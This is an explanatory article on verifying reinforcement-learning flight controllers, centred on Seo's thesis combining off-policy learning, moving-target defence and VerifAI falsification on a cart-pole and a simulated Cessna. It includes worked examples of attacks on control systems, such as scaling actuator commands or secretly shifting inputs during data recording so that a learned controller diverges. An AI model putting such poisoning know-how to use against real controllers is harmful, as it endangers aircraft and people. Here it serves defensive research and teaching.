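# Testing adversarially trained reinforcement-learning flight controllers with moving-target defence and VerifAI

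## The control loop, the attacker and the meaning of "verified"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions by trying them and scoring the results. Researchers have applied it to flight control, where the rule turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into movements of its control surfaces. Such a rule is hard to check by reading it because it consists of fitted numbers, with no record of why each has its value. Checking it is even harder if someone may be tampering with the signals the controller receives or sends.

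Seo (2022) attempted that kind of checking in *Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms in Autonomous Systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The thesis combined three existing parts. The first is a learner that works from recorded data, which Vamvoudakis had published with Fotiadis and others in 2021. The second is a moving-target defence, which randomly changes a system's configuration to put an attacker's knowledge out of date; it adapts a 2020 method by Prachi Sahoo and Vamvoudakis. The third is VerifAI, a software toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches simulations for failures. Seo tried the combination on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated Cessna 172. Seo, Sahoo and Vamvoudakis then wrote a conference paper, *Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement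 Learning Mechanisms in Aerospace Systems* (2023), for the 2023 SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Two terms in that title, "verification" and "adversarially robust", have several meanings in the literature, and it matters which one applies.

### The closed loop

When a controller has to hold an aircraft's wings level, the aircraft is the *plant*, the control engineer's word for the physical system being controlled. Its *state* is the set of numbers that describes its motion at one moment. Seo's Cessna task uses four numbers, the pitch angle, the roll angle and the rate at which each is changing. The *control input* is what the controller can set, here the ailerons, the elevator and the rudder, with the throttle fixed at 82 per cent. A *policy* is the rule that turns a measured state into a control input. A crude policy might apply a third of full left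 aileron if the right wing is ten degrees low.

An autopilot could also play back a fixed sequence of aileron movements without looking at the state at all, which engineers call open-loop control. In a *closed loop* the controller and the plant work together, and each action changes the state that the controller sees next:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the physics of the aircraft.

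To learn a policy, an algorithm needs a score. Control engineers usually write it as a cost to keep low. For roll alone it could be

$$J = \sum_t \left( q\,\varphi_t^2 + r\,u_t^2 \right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the bank angle and $u$ the aileron command. A bank of ten degrees adds $100q$ at every step and a bank of two degrees only $4q$, so large errors dominate the sum, while $r$ sets the price of moving the ailerons. Seo's cost has the same shape for all four states and all three control surfaces, plus a penalty on where the aircraft stands at the end of each time window. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside $\pi$ to bring $J$ down, and it can do so without the equations $f$, from records of how the aircraft responded to various inputs. Most of the machine-learning literature uses the opposite sign. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial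 Attacks and Training*, define a policy as a mapping from states to actions and the learner's goal as the highest expected cumulative reward. A reward is a cost with a minus in front. Either way the learner is improving an average, and a policy with an excellent average can still have a few starting states from which it loses the aircraft.

Small errors can also build up in a closed loop. Mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next, but if a policy applies slightly too little aileron, the aircraft banks a little more steeply, and that steeper bank becomes the policy's next input. In a simple model, the deviation $d_t$ from the intended flight is multiplied by a factor $a$ at each step and the policy adds an error $\varepsilon$, so $d_{t+1} = a\,d_t + \varepsilon$. With $a = 0.9$, the deviation never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. With $a = 1.1$, it passes $1{,}100\,\varepsilon$ after fifty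 steps, or five seconds at ten steps a second. An error of a hundredth of a degree per step would then produce a bank of more than eleven degrees. The factor $a$ depends on both the policy and the aircraft, so the policy's prediction error alone is not enough to determine it.

Natural stability, which makes an aircraft's disturbances die out by themselves, does not always remove the problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied policies that learn only from an expert's recorded runs, without knowing the plant's equations or interacting with the plant any further. They proved that on some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic policy of this sort does exponentially worse in operation, as the run gets longer, than its error on the expert's data would suggest. The proof uses a pair of plants that a learner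 cannot tell apart from the data. Each has an expert policy that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both plants but would not imitate the expert, while a policy that copies the expert well risks copying it onto the wrong plant.

The theorem has exceptions, including when the expert data are sufficiently spread out over the possible states. It also does not apply directly to the Georgia Tech learner, which minimises a cost and trains on deliberately exploratory flying rather than on an expert's. The same caution still applies, because a close fit to recorded data is little evidence of performance over a long flight without closed-loop testing.

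### Where an attacker can act

A tampered signal enters the same loop, and its effects can build up in the same way. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) notes that perturbations in a control task cascade along the whole trajectory, whereas an attack on an image classifier aims at one wrong answer. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the damage may take several steps to appear, which makes an attack's effect harder to measure.

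The two obvious places to interfere are the channels between controller and plant. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, write the attack as an addition to each signal:

$$\tilde{y} = y + a_y, \qquad \tilde{u} = u + a_u$$

An attacker can change the sensor readings $y$ into the values $\tilde{y}$ that the controller receives, or the controller's commands $u$ into the values $\tilde{u}$ that the plant receives. Adding five degrees to the roll reading can make a good policy hold the aircraft five degrees off level. An attack on the actuator side might make the aileron move by 0.24 of its full deflection when the policy commands 0.30.

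The plant itself is another target. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, cite an attack that drained water from an irrigation system while false level readings hid the loss. For an aircraft the counterpart would be a shifted load or a damaged surface. The parameters in $f$ change, and a policy fitted to the old ones carries on as before. (Wear and bad weather do this too, with no attacker involved, which is why robustness to attack and robustness to ordinary variation often get studied together.)

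Finally, a learned controller can be attacked through its training data, which a hand-designed controller doesn't have. An attacker who corrupts that data doesn't need to be near the aircraft when it flies, because the policy will still be bad even if every signal is clean during the flight.

Seo's attacker does its harm by corrupting the training data. While the aircraft flies to collect the data, the attacker multiplies the control input at the actuators by $1 + \lambda$, where the *attack gain* $\lambda$ lies between -0.2 and 0.2. In the notation above, $a_u = \lambda u$. The learner's calculation uses the original command, so the data pair each command with the aircraft's response to a different one. The attack gain is picked at random or set by the tester, not chosen by an optimiser. This attacker is therefore milder than the word "adversarial" usually implies in reinforcement learning,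 where the adversary typically searches for the most damaging disturbance.

The danger an attacker poses also depends on what the attacker knows. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual machine-learning definitions. A *white-box* attacker knows the policy's structure, its parameters, the training algorithm and the environment. A *black-box* attacker knows none of the policy's details, but can interact with the environment and train a stand-in policy to practise on. For instance, to attack an unknown cart-pole controller, the attacker can train another controller with a different learning algorithm and design the attack against that one.

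Control engineers classify attacks in more detail. Teixeira and colleagues do so by how much of the system's model the attacker knows, which signals the attacker can read, and which the attacker can alter. A replay attack, which records sensor readings and plays them back later, requires no knowledge of the model. A covert attack, which hides its effects from the controller's alarm, requires a full model of the plant, controller and alarm. Anand and colleagues report that much of the literature assumes the attacker has complete knowledge. They defend this assumption as a worst-case benchmark, but say that a setting in which both attacker and operator know the plant perfectly is far from reality. The operator's knowledge also matters, because an operator with an imprecise model of the plant may mistake an attack's effects for errors in the model.

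These assumptions matter a great deal for a moving-target defence, which works by making the attacker's knowledge out of date. It is probably less effective against an attacker who needs little knowledge. Seo's gain attack looks close to that case, since scaling a command requires access to the channel but hardly any understanding of the aircraft.

### What "verified" can mean

Suppose an engineer says that a wings-level controller has passed verification. The requirement might be that, from any bank under thirty degrees and in turbulence up to a stated level, the aircraft returns to within five degrees of level in ten seconds and stays there. A precise requirement like this is called a *specification*. How much the engineer's claim is worth depends on how the controller was checked against it.

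"Verified" may mean that a property has been proved for every starting state in a given set, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes how a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the property holds, typically giving a counterexample if it does not. Hobbs, Ganai and colleagues (2024) pursue this for learned aerospace controllers with k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. The guarantee applies only to the model, which may differ from the aircraft.

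A second possibility is an estimated probability of failure. The engineer draws starting states and weather at random from a stated distribution, simulates each flight and counts the failures. The estimate has a margin of error and is only as good as the distribution. Results from random runs can also be reported without a probability. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) tested a learned controller with a conventional safety layer in 1,000 simulated runs from random airspeeds, angles and rotation rates, and reported the spread of its final tracking errors. The paper calls this an "empirical robustness check" over the tested starting conditions, not a formal analysis.

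The engineer may instead have searched for a failure, which is called *falsification*. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* defines this as finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, and treats estimating the likelihood of failure as a separate task. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, makes the same distinction and notes that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification. A single failing run proves that the simulated controller does not meet its specification. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed the conditions that cause one. Better searches are steered towards failures, so the share of their runs that fail does not estimate how often the controller would fail in service.

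VerifAI's core use is falsification. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) calls the approach "simulation-based verification", treats the simulator as a black box, and leaves exhaustive search to future versions. The word "formal" in descriptions of the toolkit refers to its inputs. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes "simulations driven by formal models and specifications". The user states in a precise language which conditions to vary and what counts as failure, and the toolkit then runs tests. These tests do not prove that the untested conditions are safe.

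The broad usage is deliberate. Seshia, who also co-wrote the VerifAI paper, had already written with Sadigh and Sastry that proof is at the core of formal methods. In the same article, they chose to count best-effort searches for violations as formal verification too, noting that some people call these "semi-formal". That convention is reasonable within the field, but a reader outside it who sees "formally verified" next to "Cessna" will probably assume there is a proof.

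Seo's thesis distinguishes *performance verification*, which measures how a trained controller behaves in tests, from *stability verification*, which uses mathematics to identify unstable behaviour. It classes falsification as performance verification, which is the kind it aims to do. A later project summary, Vamvoudakis and Jiang's *An Integrated Reactive and Proactive Adversarial Learning for Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, makes the stronger claim that the framework was able to "successfully evaluate and verify the reliability" of the learning method on the Cessna. "Evaluate" is the safer verb, given what VerifAI does.

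Adversarial training, moving-target defence and falsification all appear under robustness in this literature, but they do different things, and only falsification is a test. In *adversarial training*, the policy learns while an optimised adversary disturbs the plant, the observations or the actions. The Georgia Tech work does not fully meet this definition because its attack gain is not optimised.

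| Technique | What it changes | When it acts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The policy | During learning | By itself, nothing; later tests can show better performance against the kinds and strengths of attack tried |
| Moving-target defence | The configuration of the control loop, such as which actuators or gains are active | Usually in operation; in the Georgia Tech work, while the aircraft collects training data | By itself, nothing; comparing runs with and without switching can show whether a given attack does less harm |
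| Falsification | The simulated test conditions | In simulation, before deployment | That a failure exists, and under which conditions; never that none exists |

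## How the controller learns from recorded data, and how an attack corrupts it

The learning algorithm in Seo's thesis comes from a 2021 conference paper, *Assured Learning-Based Optimal Control subject to Timed Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Fotiadis, Verginis and colleagues. They developed it for plants with unknown, nonlinear dynamics that must reach a series of target states on a timetable while avoiding unsafe zones. Their example was a simulated robot arm that had to visit three positions and avoid one obstacle. Sine-wave inputs drove the arm for 150 seconds while the computer recorded its motion. The computer then calculated a good policy from the recording and switched to it.

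The sine waves were the *behavioural policy*, the rule that drives the plant while training data are recorded. The learned policy need not resemble it. Learning one policy from data recorded under another is called *off-policy learning*. It suits aircraft because the same recorded flight can be used to evaluate any number of policies that have never flown.

### The control problem

The algorithm works in continuous time and assumes that the plant moves according to

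$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f$ describes how the state drifts when the control input is zero, and $g$ describes how strongly each input affects $\dot{x}$. The learner is not given either function. The input has to enter linearly, so doubling an aileron command must double its effect on $\dot{x}$, although the size of that effect may vary with the state.

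The error $e = x - c$ is the distance from a target state $c$. For level flight $c$ is zero, so $e$ is just the aircraft's pitch, roll and rotation rates. In terms of the error the plant becomes $\dot{e} = F(e) + G(e)u$, and the cost over a time window from $t_k$ to $t_l$ is

$$J = \int_{t_k}^{t_l} \Big( \gamma\,\big[\,Q(e) + u^{\mathsf T} R\,u\,\big] + L(e) \Big)\,dt \;+\; \Phi(e(t_l))$$

$Q$ penalises distance from the target, $R$ penalises use of the controls, and $\Phi$ penalises any error that remains at the end of the window. $L$ is a penalty that is positive inside unsafe zones and falls to zero a short distance outside them. For an aircraft, an unsafe zone might be any bank angle beyond sixty degrees.

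The number $\gamma$ sets how much ordinary performance counts against avoiding the unsafe zones and arriving on time. Fotiadis and colleagues proved that if some policy can do both, the optimal policy will too once $\gamma$ is small enough. They used 0.1. Seo used 0.8 for the cart-pole and 0.9 for the Cessna, but the parameter files for both tests set the obstacle to "None", so $L$ appears to have played no part. (The thesis leaves $\gamma$ out of its printed cost, though it reappears in the equations that follow.)

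Write $V^\star(e,t)$ for the *value*, the lowest cost still to come from error $e$ at time $t$. The best input follows from its slope:

$$u^\star = -\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,R^{-1}\,G(e)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_e V^\star(e,t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_e V^\star$ points in the direction in which the remaining cost rises fastest, and $G$ converts that direction into aileron, elevator and rudder commands. The minus sign makes these commands act to reduce the cost. A larger $R$ penalises control use more heavily, so the response is gentler.

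The value itself has to satisfy a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$\frac{\partial V^\star}{\partial t} + \nabla_e V^{\star\mathsf T}\big(F + G u^\star\big) + \gamma\big[Q + u^{\star\mathsf T} R u^\star\big] + L = 0, \qquad V^\star(e,t_l) = \Phi(e)$$

The equation means that along the best path, the remaining cost falls at the rate the aircraft incurs it. Because $u^\star$ contains the gradient of $V^\star$, the equation is nonlinear and can rarely be solved by hand. Solving it on a grid is also unattractive, because four state variables and time, with a hundred points per axis, require ten billion grid points. The equation also contains $F$ and $G$, which the learner does not have.

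### Fitting a policy without a model

*Policy iteration* avoids the nonlinearity by alternating two easier steps. The first computes the value $V_i$ of the current policy $u_i$. The second puts the gradient of $V_i$ into the formula for the best input, which gives the next policy $u_{i+1}$.

Take, for example, an invented plant with one state, $\dot{x} = x + u$, and a running cost of $x^2 + u^2$ with no time limit. Without control, the state grows exponentially. Under the policy $u = -Kx$, the cost from state $x$ is $Px^2$ with $P = (1+K^2)/(2(K-1))$, and the improved gain is $P$. Starting from $K = 3$, the successive gains are 2.5, 2.417 and 2.414, after which they no longer change to three decimal places.

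The iteration can fail if it starts from a bad policy. From $K = 0.5$, which is too weak to hold the state, the true cost is infinite, yet the formula returns $-1.25$ and the iteration ends at $-0.414$, a gain that pushes the state away from zero. Fotiadis and colleagues therefore require an *admissible* first policy, one that is continuous, keeps the plant stable and has a finite cost. They prove that every later policy is then admissible and at least as good as the one before. Seo's listing of the algorithm does not mention the admissibility requirement. *On the System Theoretic Offline Learning of Continuous-Time LQR with Exogenous Disturbances* (2025) notes that *Kleinman's algorithm*, the classical version for linear plants, also has this requirement.

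Policy iteration in this form still needs $F$ and $G$. To remove them, Fotiadis and colleagues follow $V_i$ along the recorded flight, where the input was $u$ and not $u_i$. Over an interval of length $T$,

$$V_i(t+T) - V_i(t) = -\int_t^{t+T} \Big( \gamma Q + L + \gamma\,u_i^{\mathsf T} R u_i + 2\gamma\,u_{i+1}^{\mathsf T} R\,(u - u_i) \Big)\,d\tau$$

Here $V_i(t)$ is short for the value at the error recorded at time $t$. The equation no longer contains the plant's $F$ and $G$. The recorded change in state replaces $F$. $G$ appeared only in its product with the value's gradient, and that product is, up to a known factor, the next policy $u_{i+1}$. The learner therefore doesn't need a model of how effective the ailerons are, as long as it can find the policy that already accounts for their effectiveness.

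Two unknown functions remain, $V_i$ and $u_{i+1}$. The algorithm approximates each as a weighted sum of fixed *basis functions* of the error and time, which might include terms like pitch squared or pitch times roll rate. The weights for the value form the *critic* and those for the policy form the *actor*:

$$\hat V_i = w_i^{\mathsf T}\,\psi_v(e,t) + \Phi(e), \qquad \hat u_{i+1} = W_i^{\mathsf T}\,\psi_u(e,t)$$

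Both papers call these neural networks. But the basis functions never change, so the unknown weights enter linearly, and each recorded interval $j$ yields one linear equation $\Theta_j \hat{W}_i = -\Psi_j$, where $\hat{W}_i$ stacks all the weights. $\Theta_j$ and $\Psi_j$ contain only recorded quantities, the basis functions, the chosen costs and the current policy. With more equations than unknowns, least squares picks the weights that fit best:

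$$\hat{W}_i = -\Big(\sum_j \Theta_j^{\mathsf T}\Theta_j\Big)^{-1} \sum_j \Theta_j^{\mathsf T}\Psi_j$$

The computer then recalculates $\Theta_j$ and $\Psi_j$ for the improved policy, from the same recording, and solves again until the weights stop changing. (Seo also prunes each update, as part of the moving-target defence.)

Seo's parameter file for the Cessna specifies 26 critic functions and 16 actor functions. Each of the three control surfaces needs its own actor weights, so the fit has 74 unknowns. The data are 1,200 seconds of flight divided into 3,500 intervals of about a third of a second. The simulator's time step was roughly a tenth of a second, so each integral is computed from three or four readings.

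Fotiadis and colleagues proved that the fitted value and policy come as close as desired to the optimal ones, given enough basis functions and sufficiently varied data. The theorem does not specify how many functions a particular plant needs, and Seo offers no argument that 26 and 16 are enough for an aircraft.

### Why the data must excite every state

"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding condition. In the one-state example, each interval gives the equation

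$$P\,\big[x(t+T)^2 - x(t)^2\big] \;-\; 2K'\!\int x\,(u + Kx)\,d\tau \;=\; -(1+K^2)\!\int x^2\,d\tau$$

with two unknowns, $P$ and the next gain $K'$. Suppose a tidy controller, $u = -3x$, flew the plant during the whole recording. Then both quantities that multiply the unknowns are fixed multiples of $\int x^2\,d\tau$. Every interval repeats the same equation at a different size, and a year of data would leave $P$ and $K'$ as undetermined as one second did. The learner has only ever seen $u$ and $x$ move together, so it cannot separate what the input does from what the plant does by itself.

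The remedy is to disturb the input on purpose. Researchers usually do this by adding exploration noise to the control input, according to *Optimal Output Feedback Learning Control for Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025). For a linear plant with $n$ states and $m$ inputs and no outside disturbance, the recorded data must provide $n(n+1)/2 + nm$ independent equations. The example needs two, and a linear plant with the Cessna task's four states and three inputs needs 22. *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data* (2020) compares sufficiently exciting inputs to the active exploration of other reinforcement-learning methods.

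Seo's behavioural policy adds noise to state feedback and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within bounds. It also amplifies the response to one state, chosen again at random at set intervals, which is the thesis's form of moving-target defence. No choice of policy entirely removes the trade-off between safe and informative flight. Steady, level flight is the safest to record but teaches the learner almost nothing, while informative flight requires rolling and pitching an aircraft that does not yet have a good controller.

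Excitation is also a matter of degree. Fotiadis and colleagues measure it by $\delta$, a lower bound on how much information an average interval carries about the combination of weights that is hardest to determine from the data. The longer version of their paper shows that the squared error in the weights is at most $4/\delta$ times the largest squared misfit that the basis functions leave in any one equation. If $\delta$ falls by a factor of a hundred and the misfit stays the same, the bound on the error itself grows tenfold. Such sensitivity is a known weakness of this family of methods. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, cite an analysis that found serious problems with numerical conditioning, where small errors in the data become large errors in the answer. They redesigned the excitation to reduce these problems.

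### An attack on the recording

Seo's attacker scales the commands of the behavioural policy $u_b$, so during the recording the plant follows

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,(1+\lambda)\,u_b$$

while the learner's equations use plain $u_b$. The attack never touches the finished policy.

The off-policy method would tolerate a great deal of interference if the recorded input were the one the plant received. The equations would then hold whether a pilot, a noise generator or an intruder chose the input. The attack depends entirely on a mismatch between the recorded command and the input that reaches the plant. If the log recorded measurements from a sensor on the aileron instead of the command, the attack would become just another behavioural policy.

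If $\lambda$ is constant, the recording is exactly what an aircraft with the same $f$ but controls $1+\lambda$ times as effective would have produced. The learner therefore finds the best policy for that other aircraft. Nothing in the fit looks wrong, because the data are perfectly consistent.

Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, use the same principle but interfere differently, by adding an input proportional to the state. In their main scenario the roles are reversed, and the defender alters the loop to mislead an intruder who is learning how best to disturb an aircraft. Since the alteration redefines the plant, its effect does not depend on the learning algorithm. In simulations of a linear model of the ADMIRE benchmark aircraft, two published algorithms converged to the wrong answer that the defender had calculated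 in advance. The paper also covers an attacker misleading an ordinary controller.

A single scaling factor of at most 20 per cent is a weak attack compared with those in other research, which gives the attacker more freedom. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* lets the attacker edit the stored data slightly before learning, so that the learner adopts a policy the attacker has chosen. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, treat the search for the most damaging edit as an optimisation problem with the learner's own optimisation nested inside it. Russo (2023), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, concentrates on least squares because most data-driven control algorithms, including Seo's, use it. Conventional controllers are also vulnerable. Burbano, Sasahara and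 colleagues, in *BADControl*, planted hidden faults in simple ones by corrupting the data that engineers use to tune them.

### How much harm a scaled input can do

The one-state plant shows how weak. (This is still an illustration and has nothing to do with Seo's measurements.) The true plant is $\dot{x} = x + u$, but a learner that records $u$ while the plant receives $(1+\lambda)u$ behaves as if it were $\dot{x} = x + (1+\lambda)u$. With $b = 1+\lambda$, the gain it learns is

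$$K = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + b^2}}{b}$$

On the true plant, the state then follows $\dot{x} = (1-K)x$, where $1-K$ is the closed-loop *pole*. If the pole is negative, deviations die out, and the more negative it is, the faster they do.

| Attack gain λ | Learned gain K | Pole the learner expects | True pole | Extra cost on the true plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 2.85 | -1.28 | -1.85 | 2.1% |
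| 0 | 2.41 | -1.41 | -1.41 | none |
| +0.2 | 2.14 | -1.56 | -1.14 | 1.4% |

With $\lambda = +0.2$, the controls seem stronger than they are, so the learner uses them too little and the state takes about 2 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size, instead of the possible 1.6. With $\lambda = -0.2$, the learner overcompensates, so the state settles faster than it should and the controller uses more control effort. All three loops are stable, and the extra cost is trivial.

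Larger linear plants behave the same way. A standard result is that linear-quadratic regulators (optimal controllers for linear plants with quadratic costs and no time limit) keep the loop stable when every command is multiplied by the same factor, as long as that factor is above one half. Training a controller under attack gain $\lambda$ and then flying it on the clean plant in effect multiplies its commands by $1/(1+\lambda)$. For Seo's range, this factor lies between 0.83 and 1.25, well above one half.

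An attack that changes the apparent drift of the plant is much more dangerous. If the intruder secretly adds $-2x$ to the input during the recording, the plant looks like $\dot{x} = -x + u$, which is stable by itself, and the learner settles on a gain of only 0.41. The predicted pole is $-1.41$, as in the clean case, but the true pole is $+0.59$, so the state diverges. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) reports this outcome in simulation. The attacker shifted the recorded successor states, and the real closed loop diverged exponentially even though the design software had confirmed that the apparent one was stable.

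### What the real tests add

Some of Seo's learned controllers failed outright when the input was scaled, although the linear example suggests that scaling should have little effect. On the cart-pole, negative values of $\lambda$ did more harm than positive ones, even though they make the state settle faster in the linear example. The thesis does not trace the cause. Its plants differ from the example in at least three ways, any of which could matter.

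In the example, the policy is one number, which can be determined from any sufficiently varied stretch of data. A policy that swings a hanging pole upright is a complicated nonlinear function of four variables. The 16 basis functions approximate it imperfectly, and the approximation can be trusted only in the region that the recording covered. The attack changes that region. At $\lambda = -0.2$, the same commands push the cart with a fifth less force, so the pole may swing through a smaller range and the recording may contain little data near the upright position, where the controller will need it most.

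Real inputs also have limits. Seo restricted the learned policy's commands on the Cessna to 0.6 of full deflection, which the quadratic cost does not represent. If the one-state plant had the same limit, no gain could bring it back from beyond $x = 0.6$, where the drift exceeds the largest available correction. The higher gain learned under a negative $\lambda$ also reaches the limit at $x = 0.21$, compared with 0.25 for the clean gain. Limits can distort the training data as well. X-Plane, the flight simulator, accepts surface commands between -1 and 1, so a command of 0.9 scaled up by 20 per cent becomes 1 instead of 1.08. Small commands then grow by the full 20 per cent and large ones by less, so the recording no longer matches any single aircraft.

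The same inconsistency arises if $\lambda$ varies during the recording, which Seo's random setting may allow. It can also arise without an attacker, because the Cessna learner receives pitch, roll and their rates but not airspeed. A given aileron deflection rolls an aircraft faster at higher speed, so identical entries in the recording can have different consequences. Least squares averages over such inconsistencies, and where excitation is weak, the $4/\delta$ bound allows a small inconsistency to cause a large error in the weights. A controller that fails after training at $\lambda = -0.2$ may therefore have failed mostly because its fit was fragile and would have gone wrong on clean data too. Separating the attack's effect from that of a fragile fit requires repeated training runs with $\lambda$ at zero, on recordings of the same length and with the same amount of exploration.

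## Training a policy against an adversary

An attack gain picked at random shows how a policy copes with whatever value happens to come up. Adversarial training replaces the random pick with a second learner, which looks for the most damaging disturbance while the policy learns to cope with it. The usual formulation is a two-player game:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big], \qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,a_t), \quad u_t=\pi(x_t), \quad a_t=\mu(x_t), \quad \|a_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

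Here $c$ is the cost of one step, and $a_t$ is the disturbance the adversary chooses with its policy $\mu$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) writes the same problem with a reward instead, which the policy maximises and the adversary minimises. The game is *zero-sum*, which means one player's gain is the other's loss.

The adversary's *budget*, $\varepsilon$, is the largest disturbance it may apply. An adversary with no limit could crash any aircraft, and the policy would learn nothing from it. Setting the budget therefore means deciding how strong an attacker or gust, or how large a modelling error, the controller has to withstand.

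### What robustness costs

Take an invented plant with one state, in which

$$x_{t+1} = (1.5 - bk)\,x_t$$

Without control, a deviation grows by half at every step. The gain $k$ is the policy, and $b$ is the strength of the controls. $b$ is 1.2 on 90 per cent of flights and 0.8 on the other 10 per cent, perhaps because ice has built up.

An ordinary learner minimises the average squared deviation, which gives $k = 1.5\,\mathbb{E}[b]/\mathbb{E}[b^2] = 1.28$. The multiplier is then 0.04 in size on a common flight and 0.48 on a rare one, so one step reduces a ten-degree bank to 0.4 or 4.8 degrees. In the minimax version, an adversary picks $b$, and the best gain is the one that makes the two cases equally bad, $k = 1.5$. The multiplier is then 0.3 in size in both cases, so one step reduces the same bank to three degrees.

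The worst-case gain reduces the deviation on the rare flight from 4.8 degrees to 3, but increases it on the common flight from 0.4 to 3. The average squared deviation is nearly four times as high. If any deviation above four degrees causes a crash, the trade is well worth making, because one flight in ten crashes with the average-case gain and none crash with the worst-case gain. If a deviation of five degrees is harmless, the extra robustness has no benefit.

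An ordinary learner would also choose $k = 1.5$ if the weak-control case came up on 60 per cent of flights instead of 10. An adversary has roughly this effect on training, because it makes rare bad conditions common.

A policy with memory could outperform both gains. If $b$ stays fixed for the whole flight, the policy can work it out after one step and then set $k = 1.5/b$ to remove the remaining deviation. Several of the controllers described below rely on some version of this method.

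For linear plants with quadratic costs, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much adversarial robustness raises the cost in ordinary conditions. The disturbance is limited in average power, so the adversary can hold back in some steps to produce one strong gust. The upper bound on the extra cost scales as $\sigma^2/(\gamma^4\nu)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ordinary noise and $\nu$ measures how well the controls can move the state that is hardest to move. The parameter $\gamma$ falls as the adversary's budget rises, and halving it multiplies the bound by sixteen. Robustness therefore adds little cost when the controls can easily move every state, but the paper's lower bound shows that the added cost is large when disturbances can easily move the closed-loop state.

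### The alternating loop

For most plants, nobody can solve the game exactly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approximation that most later work builds on. The method first holds the adversary fixed and uses simulated episodes to improve the policy. Then it holds the policy fixed and uses new episodes to improve the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the policy's. The two phases repeat until neither player changes much.

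Their adversary pushed on chosen points of simulated robots, and its budget was the largest force it could apply. The aim was to prepare the policy for modelling errors more than for sabotage. If a simulator underestimates friction, the real robot behaves as if an extra force were opposing its motion, so a policy that tolerates the adversary's forces should also tolerate wrong values for friction or mass. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance.

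On a pendulum balanced on a cart, the adversary learned an attack that a human tester could easily miss. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. The adversarially trained policies performed better when masses and friction changed, and they seemed to lose little performance when there was no disturbance. Without disturbance, the best of them scored 5,854 on a walking robot, against 5,418 for ordinary training. They tied on the pendulum and were about one per cent behind on two other tasks. These results are consistent with the one-state example, where the ordinary learner finds the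 best average gain exactly. Deep reinforcement learning usually stops short of the best policy, which leaves room for an adversary to improve the average as well.

### Tampering with readings and commands

The adversary can also falsify the policy's observations instead of changing the plant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train such an adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. It adds an error of limited size to each reading. On an aircraft, the limit would be the largest offset that a faulty or hacked sensor could show without being rejected. The adversary can be trained by running the policy repeatedly, without access to its parameters. Policies that remember earlier readings tended to be more robust, presumably because they can compare a false reading with the ones before it.

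An adversary that alters the commands usually mixes in its own:

$$\bar{u}_t = (1-\alpha)\,u_t + \alpha\,a_t$$

The budget $\alpha$ is the adversary's share of the final command. Seo's attack gain also acts on commands, but it can only enlarge or shrink them, so it has no effect when the command is zero. An adversary that mixes in its own command can change the final command at any time and in any direction. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the adversary's share as the policy learns.

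### Tests on simulated aircraft

The closest match to the Cessna problem is a study by Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. It simulates a 4.9-kilogram model of a Cessna 150 with sensor noise, turbulence and steady winds of 3 to 7 metres a second. The policy must follow figure-eight paths. The adversary alters the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on their size and rate of change that the researchers derived from flight data.

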